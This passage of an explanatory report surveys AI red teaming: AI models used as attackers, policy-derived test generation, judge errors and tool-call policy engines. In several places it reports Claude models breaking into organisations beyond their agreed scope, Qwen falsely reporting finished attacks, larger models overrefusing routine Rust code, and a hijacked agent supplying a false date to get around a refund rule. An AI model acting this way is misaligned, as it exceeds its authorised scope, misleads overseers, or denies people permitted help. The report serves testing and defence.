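The obvious remedy is to teach each group some of what the other knows. Some employers in the UK interviews thought penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, already needed to understand how AI models work. But training goes out of date quickly, and one firm joked that a module written on Monday could be obsolete by Friday. Others complained that there were too few courses and certificates.

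In ISC2's (2026) survey of 995 security managers, 47% named AI as their most pressing training need and 53% named lack of time as the main obstacle. Nearly all (94%) believed their training was keeping up or ahead, which is evidence against a crisis, although the managers were rating programmes they helped to run.

Courses can't replace practice, and the junior jobs that used to provide it may be disappearing. In the UK figures, the share of job advertisements open to people with less than a year's experience fell from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024. SC Media reports that senior cybersecurity roles grew by 65% and junior ones by only 5.9%. The work can also drive people away. Majumdar and colleagues note that reading harmful content and thinking like an attacker can damage testers' mental health. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting testers' exposure and offering them support.

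Shared methods, such as rules of engagement, are quicker to adopt. Rules of engagement set out which systems a team may attack and how, before testing starts. Claude models broke into three real organisations after a misunderstanding about internet access, an issue a cyber team would expect to settle beforehand.

Security's rules for reporting flaws transfer less easily to AI. A security researcher normally tells the maker about a flaw first and publishes after the maker fixes it, but many jailbreaks can't be fully fixed, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Sinha and colleagues suggest recording each general weakness separately from the attacks that exploit it, and waiting longer before publishing.

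### Auditors and the new state laws

Two state laws will add to the demand for independent testers. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors.

The audits may need few people overall. If ten developers each needed eight auditors for three months, the work would total 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time for a year. But if all ten audits fell in the same quarter, they would need 80 people at once, each with rare skills and no recent ties to the developer. The people who know these models best are often those who worked on them, so a strict independence rule would shrink the pool further. The UK survey also lists audit and assurance among the most common skills gaps in cybersecurity firms, even before this new demand.

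Auditors need far less knowledge of attacks to check that a developer followed its own procedures than to try to break its model, and audit firms can expand procedural audits faster. A procedural audit could find every document in order even if nobody had ever sent the model a hostile message. A registry would help developers find auditors, but a listing would show competence only if the state also checked what the auditors can do.

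### Opening the test to the public

Public red teaming can find talented testers without screening their CVs. Majumdar and colleagues describe an exercise held at the hacker conference DEF CON, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, as the largest of its kind. One Gray Swan participant, working alone, found a weakness common to most of the models. An employer screening for certificates might never have met that person.

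Crowdsourced testing suits attacks that need only typed prompts and persistence. A company can't easily let strangers into its payment system, and it would be reckless to ask the public to extract instructions for a biological weapon. Participants also see the model's replies but usually not the code around it, so they can show that an attack works, but the company still needs its own experts to decide which part of the system to repair.

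### AI systems as testers

If expert testers are scarce, AI systems might do part of their work. Erdem measured the reliability of AI attackers by running four models 100 times each against a server with three vulnerable services and counting how often they broke into all three. Erdem notes that earlier studies of such attackers typically ran each model between one and ten times.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and Qwen2.5-Coder, a small open model, in 25. The overloaded service cut short Claude's other 39 runs, so all of its uninterrupted runs succeeded. With 100 runs per model, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the order of Claude and GPT-4o-mini could be chance.

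Repeating a test can make up for some unreliability. If Qwen's runs were independent, ten runs would have about a 94% chance of including at least one full success. Someone who ran it only once would most likely not see a full success, and might conclude that the server was fairly safe. In 52 runs, Qwen also reported that it had finished before it had broken into every service. A company that relied on these reports would have received a false assurance in more than half of its tests.

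Gemini was the most reliable attacker, but it used 48 different strategies in 100 runs, while GPT-4o-mini used 98. A team looking for unknown weaknesses might prefer an attacker that tries more strategies, even if it fails more often.

The experiment made the task easier for the models in some ways. Erdem's instructions listed the stages of the attack, his program prompted a model that got stuck to move on, and the weaknesses were standard ones, such as a guessable password. But all four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

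More importantly, the server contained no AI system, so the results cover only the security half of the work. On the AI half, the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran showed that people still find attacks an automated attacker misses. Neither experiment tested whether a program can choose the right repair for a system like the invoice agent.

People also have to check what AI testers report. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Over the previous year, 63% had spent more time reviewing its output, and 89% had seen its recommendations lead to a wrong outcome at their organisation, though the survey doesn't show how often. Checking a reported break-in, or a report that there was nothing to find, takes much the same expertise as doing the test, so automation saves less of the scarcest experts' time than one might expect from the number of runs.

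## Turning a written policy into tests

A tester needs a standard to judge whether a reported failure is real. Suppose a bank instructs its customer-service assistant to "do no harm", and the assistant explains to a customer how criminals steal card details. The customer may want to avoid fraud or to commit it. Two careful testers could disagree about whether this reply breaks the instruction, and the instruction is too vague to settle it.

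Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, observes that traditional testing relies on deterministic behaviour and well-defined oracles, and that machine learning violates both assumptions. Testers can handle varying answers by repeating each test, but to make up for the missing oracle, someone must decide before the test which outputs count as failures.

### A line that a tester can check

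A policy boundary is a line between permitted and forbidden behaviour, stated precisely enough for a tester to tell which side a result falls on. The rule "The assistant must not reveal one customer's balance to another" nearly meets this standard, because a tester with the account records can check any reply against it.

A list of harms is usually too vague to show whether a reply is a failure, because it names only topics, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. The bank's assistant, for example, has to discuss fraud with its victims.

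A tester can't use the model's own refusals to decide what the policy forbids, because that would be checking the model against itself, much like using a test oracle built from a program's recorded behaviour. Models also refuse things that nobody meant to forbid. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) describe a request for code using Rust's "unsafe" types, a routine feature of the programming language. Larger models refused it, while smaller versions recognised it as harmless.

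Laws are a better starting point, but most legal duties fall on the company, not the model. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and had three language models classify each one by whether an AI assistant could obey or break it in a single response or tool call. By majority vote, 68% of the obligations in AI developers' own specifications met this test, but only 32% of those in AI-transparency laws and 25% of those in financial conduct rules did. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. A tester can check whether a chatbot discloses this, but the legal duty concerns the design, so the company itself has to write the rule for the chatbot.

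These percentages are approximate. A human expert who checked 60 of the models' decisions would have kept 94% of the obligations the models kept from developers' specifications and two-thirds of those they kept from conduct rules. But the expert would also have kept more than half of the obligations the models rejected from the specifications, so the true gap is probably wider.

### From a clause to a query

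A clause that forbids something also defines what an attack has to achieve. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive tests from policies. Its system, POLARIS, started from 16 policies by nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulations. The paper's worked example is the clause "Do not compromise the privacy of others."

1. A language model splits compound clauses into single rules, so that a ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two. It then picks out who acts, what they do and what they do it to. Here these are a user, "compromise" and privacy.
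2. The model rewrites the rule in first-order logic, a notation for statements about every member of a group:

   ∀*p* ∀*x* ∀*y*: User(*x*) ∧ Person(*y*) ∧ Privacy(*p*, *y*) → F(Compromise(*x*, *p*))

In the formula, ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and F means "it is forbidden that". The formula therefore forbids every user *x* from compromising the privacy *p* of any person *y*. POLARIS combines the rules into a graph, with people and things as points and actions as links between them, and merges near-synonyms such as "client" and "user". A language model then adds plausible links that no policy mentions, for instance that privacy includes medical records. A program takes a random walk through the graph, and its path is an abstract scenario, such as privacy, medical records, unauthorised access. Another language model turns the path into a request with an innocent-sounding setting. In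 the example, someone wants a neighbour's medical records for a research project and asks how to get past the hospital's encryption.

Each query is linked to the policy clause it came from. If a model complies with the query, the tester can tell the developer which rule it broke, which is hard to do with a jailbreak found by trial and error.

The logic is still imprecise because the formula uses the word "compromise" without defining it. A tester who was unsure whether a reply compromised someone's privacy would still be unsure after reading the formula. POLARIS produces the test inputs, and Lu and colleagues use separate judge models as the oracle.

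### Clause coverage and what POLARIS found

Lu and colleagues measure how much of a policy their tests reach:

clause coverage = (clauses with at least one violating query) / (all clauses in the policy)

A violating query is a request that would lead to a violation if the model complied. The policy clause it tests counts as covered even if every model refuses the request. In AutoPI's technique coverage, by contrast, a technique counts as covered only after an attack has succeeded.

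POLARIS scored 100% on all 13 policy sources for which Lu and colleagues report coverage, as expected, because it builds its queries from the policies' clauses. AirBench, an existing benchmark also derived from policies and regulations, reached 100% on nine of the 13 and at least 87.5% on the rest. MaliciousInstruct, a smaller set, covered only 46% of OpenAI's clauses.

The score also depends on whether each query tests its intended clause. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the uncovered clause prohibits extracting content from the AI company Mistral's products by unauthorised methods, but the query they present as targeting it is about how to create counterfeit currency. The random walk had combined that clause with one about illegal activities, and the finished query tests only the clause about illegal activities.

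Lu and colleagues ran the queries against several small open models to compare the number of failures found. The table gives the number of successful attacks counted by one judge, GPT-5-mini. The curiosity-driven method, which uses a language model to generate attacks and rewards it for novelty, had the same number of queries as POLARIS, but the fixed benchmarks did not.

| Model tested | POLARIS | Curiosity-driven method | Best fixed benchmark |
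|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 832 | 20 | 1,034 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3,716 | 224 | 1,391 |
| Qwen 7B | 11,150 | 2,294 | 2,100 |
| Mistral 7B | 13,722 | 84 | 2,850 |

The comparison with the curiosity-driven method is fair, and its results are mostly lopsided. We learn little from the comparison with fixed benchmarks, because a benchmark can't produce more failures than it has prompts. Lu and colleagues justify counting failures instead of measuring a rate by arguing that fuzzing also aims to find as many faults as possible at low cost. Their 28,660 queries cost only $70.52, though that excludes the cost of running and judging the models.

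The formal logic contributed only a little to these results. When Lu and colleagues skipped it and gave a language model the policy text, 88.9% of the queries matched the prohibitions, compared with 92.9% for the full system. POLARIS handles only single requests, so it doesn't test agents or long conversations.

### Why one query per clause is not enough

Suppose the bank's policy contains this clause: "The assistant must not recommend a particular investment to a customer on the basis of the customer's circumstances." The table shows four exchanges with a customer who is 58 and has £40,000 in savings.

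| Case | Customer's request | Assistant's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | Gives her age and savings and asks where to invest | Tells her to buy the bank's bond fund because she will retire soon | forbidden |
| Clearly permitted | Asks what a bond fund is | Explains how bond funds work | permitted |
| Borderline | Gives her age and asks what people like her usually do | Explains that many people near retirement hold more bonds, and adds that the bank sells one bond fund | unclear |
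| Borderline | Asks for a story about an adviser whose client is 58 and has £40,000 | Writes a story in which the adviser chooses the bank's bond fund | unclear |

The first request alone gives the clause 100% coverage, and one equally blunt request for each clause gives the whole policy 100%. An assistant that refused every message containing the word "fund" would pass the test for this clause, although it would also refuse to tell a customer what a bond fund is. An assistant that recommended funds whenever a customer asked for a story would pass too. Statement coverage had the same weakness in the payment program, where one test was enough for 100%.

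A tester could use MC/DC to choose a better set of tests. The clause has two conditions: the reply recommends a particular investment, and the recommendation depends on the customer's circumstances. The tester should also look for replies that meet only one of them. For example, the assistant could calculate a customer's years until retirement without naming an investment, or it could recommend the same fund of the month to every customer. This clause permits both replies, though the bank's other rules may not.

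The tester can't set these conditions directly, as she could in the payment program, because she writes only the request and the model writes the reply. She can only send requests that make each combination likely, then check which combinations occurred.

More tests won't settle the borderline cases, which depend on what the bank meant. The bank could add that a reply counts as a recommendation if a reasonable customer would think it was meant for her. Both replies would then probably be violations, but testers would still have to judge what a reasonable customer would think. Or the bank could forbid the assistant from naming any investment once a customer has mentioned her age, income or savings. A simple program could check most of that rule, but a customer who had mentioned her age could no longer ask what a particular fund charges. The bank may have to choose between a rule that is easy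 to test and one that matches what it meant.

### Testing models against published specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each developer wants its models to behave. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is 79 pages long, much longer than its 2023 predecessor. Outsiders can test a model against such a document without inventing their own standard. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* classifies the results of such tests as behavioural evidence, which it distinguishes from evidence about a developer's internal processes, and finds significant gaps in both.

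Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argued in *SpecEval* that a model should follow its developer's specification at least when another copy of that model is the judge. To test this, they wrote 20 prompts for each of 118 statements in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's figure may reflect the choice of document as much as the models, because the document was a 2022 list of rules for an earlier system, Sparrow. They also selected prompts to draw out both good and bad replies, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models break their rules in ordinary use.

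OpenAI has since released its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It has 596 prompts for 225 clauses, which cover every section of the Model Spec that concerns text. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Each clause has only two or three prompts on average, and Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". The prompts describe simple everyday situations, not attacks, so a high score isn't evidence of security.

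Rhodes and Singer, who work for the company Confidential Core AI, wrote four hostile prompts for each rule: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a boundary case and an attempt to pressure the model. On the Model Spec's hard constraints, which contain words such as "must", GPT-4o failed 58 of 160 tests, or 36%. From the same replies, Rhodes and Singer also report that it failed 71% of the hard constraints, counting a constraint as failed if the model broke it in any of its tests.

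Rhodes and Singer used a version of OpenAI's Model Spec that was 16 months newer than GPT-4o, which partly excuses GPT-4o's failures. On a matched set of tests, GPT-4o failed 42% and the newer GPT-5.5 failed 32%. The two Claude models failed 0 of 88 tests and 3 of 87 on Claude's constitution, but about 19% on the Model Spec. Every model scored higher on the constitution, including models from companies with no connection to either document, so a comparison between developers has to allow for one document being harder to follow. Rhodes and Singer believed they were the first to test leading models against their developers' own specifications, but Ahmed and colleagues had done so a year earlier.

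Two gaps in this test matter for security. First, Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules, all but one from developers' specifications, because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers prohibit. The missing tests are therefore largely those for the most dangerous requests. Second, passing all four tests for a rule is weak evidence that a model follows it. If the four were a random sample, passing them would rule out only violation rates above about 53%.

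### Vague terms and conflicting clauses

Some failures in these tests come from the wording of the rule. Ahmed and colleagues looked at a statement in OpenAI's specification about preventing imminent harm, under which the assistant should help in a dangerous situation but also acknowledge its lack of expertise and offer only generic advice. When models gave instructions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the judges marked the responses non-compliant for being too specific. Nearly all the models scored badly on this statement, and a reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models ignored emergencies.

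Turning a policy into tests can introduce errors. Rhodes and Singer found that their extraction program tended to drop qualifying words. For example, OpenAI's specification states that refusals should typically be kept to a sentence. If the test omits "typically", a justified two-sentence refusal counts as a violation, so such errors make models look worse than they are.

Clauses can also conflict. Zhang and colleagues, whose team included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab, searched for such conflicts systematically. They had language models write requests that force a choice between two good values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. The team tested twelve models on more than 300,000 of these scenarios and found over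 70,000 in which the models' behaviour diverged substantially.

Zhang and colleagues then tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they behaved alike and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. The researchers argue that if five different replies to a request all break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. In some cases, they found that one principle required the model to assume the user had good intentions while another required it to withhold risky information, so both complying and refusing broke a rule. But hard requests can also expose a weakness that all five models share. The counts fit both explanations, so someone has to read the cases to tell which applies, as Zhang and colleagues did for a selection.

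The judges had trouble with the wording too. Three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read the full specification and assessed the same 5,000 replies. On average, two judges agreed on 72% of them. That sounds respectable, but each judge found a problem with about 40% of replies, so two judges who guessed at that rate would agree about half the time:

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52

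Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In one disputed case, which could have come from the bank's own assistant, a user asked for a full account of how the bank's algorithm decides on loans. The model replied that it had no access to any bank's algorithm and offered a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted the reply, but o3 classed it as financial advice without the required disclaimer. A second reading by either judge wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they differ on what the rule requires.

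Developers can use such disputes to improve a policy by defining a term, adding an example or, where clauses conflict, stating which one takes priority. More detailed instructions for the judge also help. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes how researchers turned Claude's constitution into 329 items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, the source passage and guidance for the judge. For some items, the judge removes the user's stated opinion from the request, obtains new replies and checks whether their substance has changed. The judge can detect flattery this way without knowing the correct answer.

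### Authorised scope

For an agent, the most useful boundary is often its authorised scope, meaning the systems it may access and the actions it may take. A reply can be correct and harmless but still out of scope. Zhou gives the example of an assistant placed in a clinical research platform to answer questions about the software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even technically correct advice could breach regulations or professional rules.

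Suppose a developer will release an agent only if it reliably stays within its authorised scope. Scope is easier to test than harm because logs record which systems an agent contacted and which commands it ran, but the scope has to be specific. If a company asks an agent to find weaknesses in "the booking system", a tester can't tell whether the payment server that the booking system relies on is included. If the company lists two server addresses and forbids changes to either, the tester can check every action against the list. The developer also has to define "reliably" with a number. To show that the agent leaves its scope in fewer than one run in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a violation. Those runs would have to include situations where leaving the scope would help the agent, such as a task it can't finish with the access it has.

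### When the judge is wrong

Even with a clear boundary, every output must be checked against it, usually by a judge model in large tests. Suppose a test produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are real violations. The judge detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Acceptable output | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
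| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

The judge labels about 98% of the outputs correctly, but fewer than one in five of the outputs it flags are real violations. A team that counted every flag as a violation would report a violation rate of 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate of 0.5%. The problem is worst for well-protected models, because false alarms come from acceptable outputs, and almost all of these models' outputs are acceptable.

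Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relationship. If *α* is the true rate, *d* the share of violations that the judge detects and *f* the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = *d* × *α* + *f* × (1 − *α*)

A team that knows *d* and *f* can solve this for the true rate:

*α* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

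With the numbers above, (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) gives 0.5%, the true rate. But when violations are rare, a small error in *f* causes a large error in the result. If the team believed that *f* was 1.5% instead of 2%, it would calculate a true rate of about 1.1%, more than double the correct figure. Measuring *f* to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 outputs that people had confirmed as acceptable.

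Using the judge as a filter is often more practical. At ten minutes per output, people could review the 244 flagged outputs in about 41 hours, compared with almost 1,700 for all 10,000. They would confirm 45 violations and miss five. This works well for finding failures to fix, but the team still can't claim that the other 9,756 outputs are clean.

Testers can also check the grader before relying on it. For each prompt in OpenAI's evaluation, Guo and Wolfe's team wrote hypothetical replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the grader, using a short scoring guide, gave the same labels. When it didn't, they investigated whether the guide, the grader or the human label was wrong. The bank could do the same with its four sample replies after deciding whether the two borderline ones are compliant.

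A judge that nobody has checked in this way can be badly wrong. Lu and colleagues used five judges to count how often the curiosity-driven method succeeded against Llama-2. Four counted between 16 and 25 successes, and the fifth counted 11,055. Against Qwen3-8B, GPT-5-mini counted 4,389 successes for POLARIS and DeepSeek-R1 counted 520. The 520 may be a misprint, because it would put POLARIS behind AirBench, whereas according to the accompanying text POLARIS led under both judges.

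### When two success rates can be compared

People often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these claims have no sound basis, and set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its quantity.

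Their main example of the first problem is a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers generated 392 replies to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, they generated a single reply. Repetition alone could produce much of this difference, because a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

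Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often harmful requests succeed when they are simply repeated. An earlier study had reported that plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, succeeded 31% of the time on one Llama 2 model, while the best of 17 jailbreaks succeeded 88% of the time given about 50 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely, the requests succeeded 83% of the time. The judges in the two studies weren't identical, so the five-point difference means little, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage came from the number of attempts.

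Measurement can fail because the prompts don't match the policy. The same earlier study used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' policies, and reported success rates above 80% for political requests on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, would clearly be allowed in two, and would be borderline in seven. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such questions isn't necessarily unsafe, because the testers had wrongly classified them as violations.

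It can also fail because the judge makes different errors on different models. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. On the first model, it detects 76% of violations and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable outputs, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks considerably less safe, though only the judge's errors differ. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often misclassified a safe pattern in Claude 2.1's outputs as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models.

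Rhodes and Singer's results are more encouraging about rankings. They had three judges from different companies score the same stored replies from seven models. One model's overall compliance score varied by as much as 22 percentage points between judges. However, the order of the models hardly changed, and the only two models that swapped places were two points apart. Rhodes and Singer therefore advise users to trust the ranking and quote any absolute score with its range across judges.

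That advice is reasonable for models that are far apart, but it doesn't remove the problem Chouldechova and colleagues describe. In Rhodes and Singer's data, agreement between judges fell from 84% on the Claude models to 64% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so at least some judges made more mistakes on some models than on others. Three judges could also share a bias and agree on a wrong ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack, which requires people to label a sample of outputs from each.

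None of this applies to a team that only wants to know whether a failure is possible. If the bank's assistant reveals one customer's balance to another, and a person confirms it by checking the transcript against the account records, the bank has a violation to fix, whatever the success rate.

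## Boundaries enforced by code outside the model

Judge models sometimes mislabel another model's output. When that output is a request to use a tool, an ordinary program can check it before the tool runs. For example, a refund request contains an amount and an account number, and a program can check both against fixed limits without interpreting any prose. Engineers can test that program by conventional methods because people wrote the cases it handles into its code.

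A language model can't move money by itself. It writes a request, and the program around it carries the request out. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, two scientists at the cloud provider argue that security controls belong at this point and that engineers should treat the model as untrusted. The check has three steps:

1. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as "refund, order 5512, $80".
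2. A policy engine, a program that compares requests with explicit rules, intercepts the call. It looks up any other facts it needs in records that the model can't alter.
3. If the rules permit the call, the tool runs. Otherwise the engine blocks the call and may return an error, so that the agent can try something else.

Many policy engines block by default, so a call runs only if a rule permits it. A prompt injection that changes the model's requests doesn't change which calls the engine permits.

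### Testing a refund rule

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue a refund only if it is at most $100, goes to the original payer and is for an order less than 30 days old.

| Test | At most $100 | Original payer | Under 30 days | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | block |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | block |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | block |
| 5 | no | no | yes | block |
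| 6 | no | yes | no | block |
| 7 | yes | no | no | block |
| 8 | no | no | no | block |

The first four tests achieve MC/DC, because tests 2 to 4 each differ from test 1 in one condition and in the outcome. All eight together cover every combination of conditions. The number of tests is the same whether the model has seven billion parameters or several hundred billion, and the shop doesn't have to repeat them when it changes the model.

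The eight tests cover every combination of true and false, but not every value. They could miss a bug where the programmer wrote "less than $100" instead of "at most $100". They could also miss a refund of −$50, which is under the limit but might charge the customer. A tester would add cases at the edges, such as $100, $100.01, zero, and orders exactly 29 and 30 days old.

If the rule works, the number of attempts doesn't matter. An attacker who has hijacked the model can request a $5,000 refund a million times, and the engine will block every request. By contrast, a model that resists 99.9% of attacks will probably fail against someone who can try 3,000 times.

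### Two assumptions

This guarantee holds only if every action goes through the check. If the agent also has a command line and the payment system's password, it can issue refunds without going through the policy engine. Testers can look for such routes with ordinary security methods, by checking which passwords and network connections the agent has.

The attacker must also be unable to alter the data the engine relies on. AWS gives the example of a discount rule that uses the customer's tier and the order quantity. The tier comes from a login token that the model can't change, but the quantity comes from the model's own tool call.

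Some arguments from the model are safe to use, such as the refund amount, because the tool pays exactly the number that the engine checked. The order date is a claim about the past, which a hijacked model could falsify. One of AWS's sample rules blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order but takes the order date from the tool call. As written, the rule would apparently let a model get around the limit by supplying a later date.

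The engine should instead use the order number to look up the date and the payer in the shop's records. If the model supplies the wrong order number, the money still goes to whoever paid for that order.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also controls where information can go. It builds on a 2023 design by Willison that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other processes untrusted text, such as e-mails and web pages, but can't use tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan, so instructions hidden in an e-mail can't change the plan.

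*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission to CAISI from the think tank CNAS, explains why separating the models isn't enough. In its example, the plan is to read Bob's e-mail, write a reply and send it to Bob. Hidden text in the e-mail can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the second model report the attacker's address as Bob's.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on extending the design. The interpreter checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. In the example, the policy accepts only addresses from a contact list the user has approved, so the interpreter blocks the reply. An attacker could presumably still divert a reply to the wrong person on that list.

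According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". However, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a competing design, says that CaMeL reduces the agent's usefulness and requires changes to its internal structure. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, describes the balance between security and usefulness as strong, but expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL evidently makes agents somewhat less useful, though these accounts don't quantify the loss.

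### Progent

Progent leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A rule might allow messages only to a user called Alice. No fixed set of rules suits every task, so a language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

An attacker could try to trick this model into loosening the rules. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, to compare the old and new rules. If A(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

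A(*P*_new) ⊆ A(*P*_old)

A change to the rules requires approval only if the new rules allow something the old ones blocked. Only 6% of the changes in AgentDojo required approval, so a person could review them without much work. The solver can't judge whether a new permission is legitimate, because a to-do list that the user asked the agent to follow and a prompt injection may both require one.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
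|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB (Agent Security Bench) | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests Progent approved every change automatically to simulate a careless user. The results therefore mainly measure how well a language model writes rules, not how much protection the approval step gives. When the researchers simulated a careful reviewer, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

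Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the rule-writing model, and these raised the attack success rate only slightly. This is encouraging, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested, though the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could loosen Progent's rules, though it appears to discuss an earlier version. The solver now detects such changes, but someone still has to refuse them.

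### AgentSpec and Cedar

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. Before any money transfer, one rule checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, prompts the user to confirm.

In one experiment, researchers gave a coding agent risky instructions and checked the programs it tried to run against handwritten rules. According to their published counts, the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 333 of 364 (91%) excluding two categories in which the programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless.

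On simulated household tasks, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous action in the test, while the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took a few milliseconds, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for a typical run. These are good results for known risks, but the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested.

Commercial products now use the same approach. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a policy engine that intercepts tool calls outside the agent's code. Customers can write its rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or have a language model translate them from prose. The engine also hides tools from the agent if the rules would always block them.

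Cedar has no loops, which makes its rules easier to analyse mathematically. A program can prove that a rule permits every request or none, or that a new version permits more than the old one. In one of AWS's examples, a shop gives discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. An editor changes the exception to "limited editions in quantities over 200". An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, and the analysis shows that the new rule is more permissive, even though the extra condition looks stricter.

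This kind of analysis can't detect that a shop wrote 90 days when it meant 30. AWS is also promoting its own product, and its account omits how many attacks the engine stopped and how many tasks agents completed.

### Translating prose into executable rules

Companies usually write their policies in prose, and someone has to turn them into code. Two studies by Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, who work at Apple, use a language model to translate the policies into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent.

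*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) uses a model to split a text into individual policies and then identify each policy's decision, person, action, resource, purpose and any conditions. The system checks these parts against the organisation's list of valid terms and generates the rule. It then tests the rule with requests that should be allowed (positive tests) and requests that should be blocked (negative tests). For "nurses may read prescriptions", a positive test is a request from a nurse to read a prescription, and a negative test is the same request from a receptionist.

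The later study, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), adds more checks and a comparison with a single prompt. It uses 372 of the same 485 policy statements, chosen because the dataset names a person, an action and a resource for each. The table converts that study's percentages into counts.

| | Prose2Policy | Structured Decomposition |
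|---|---|---|
| Statements | 485 | 372 |
| Accepted for translation | 389 | 206 |
| Rules that compiled | 371 | 201 |
| Passed the positive test | 305 | 191 |
| Passed the negative test | 367 | 198 |
| Passed every check | not reported | 187 (50.3%) |

A single prompt to the same model produced fully correct rules for 15.3% of the statements, mainly because it usually returned no code. On the 77 statements that both methods translated, the structured system got 90.9% right and the single prompt got 74.0% right. But the structured system rejected 166 statements as incomplete, although the dataset lists all three required parts for each.

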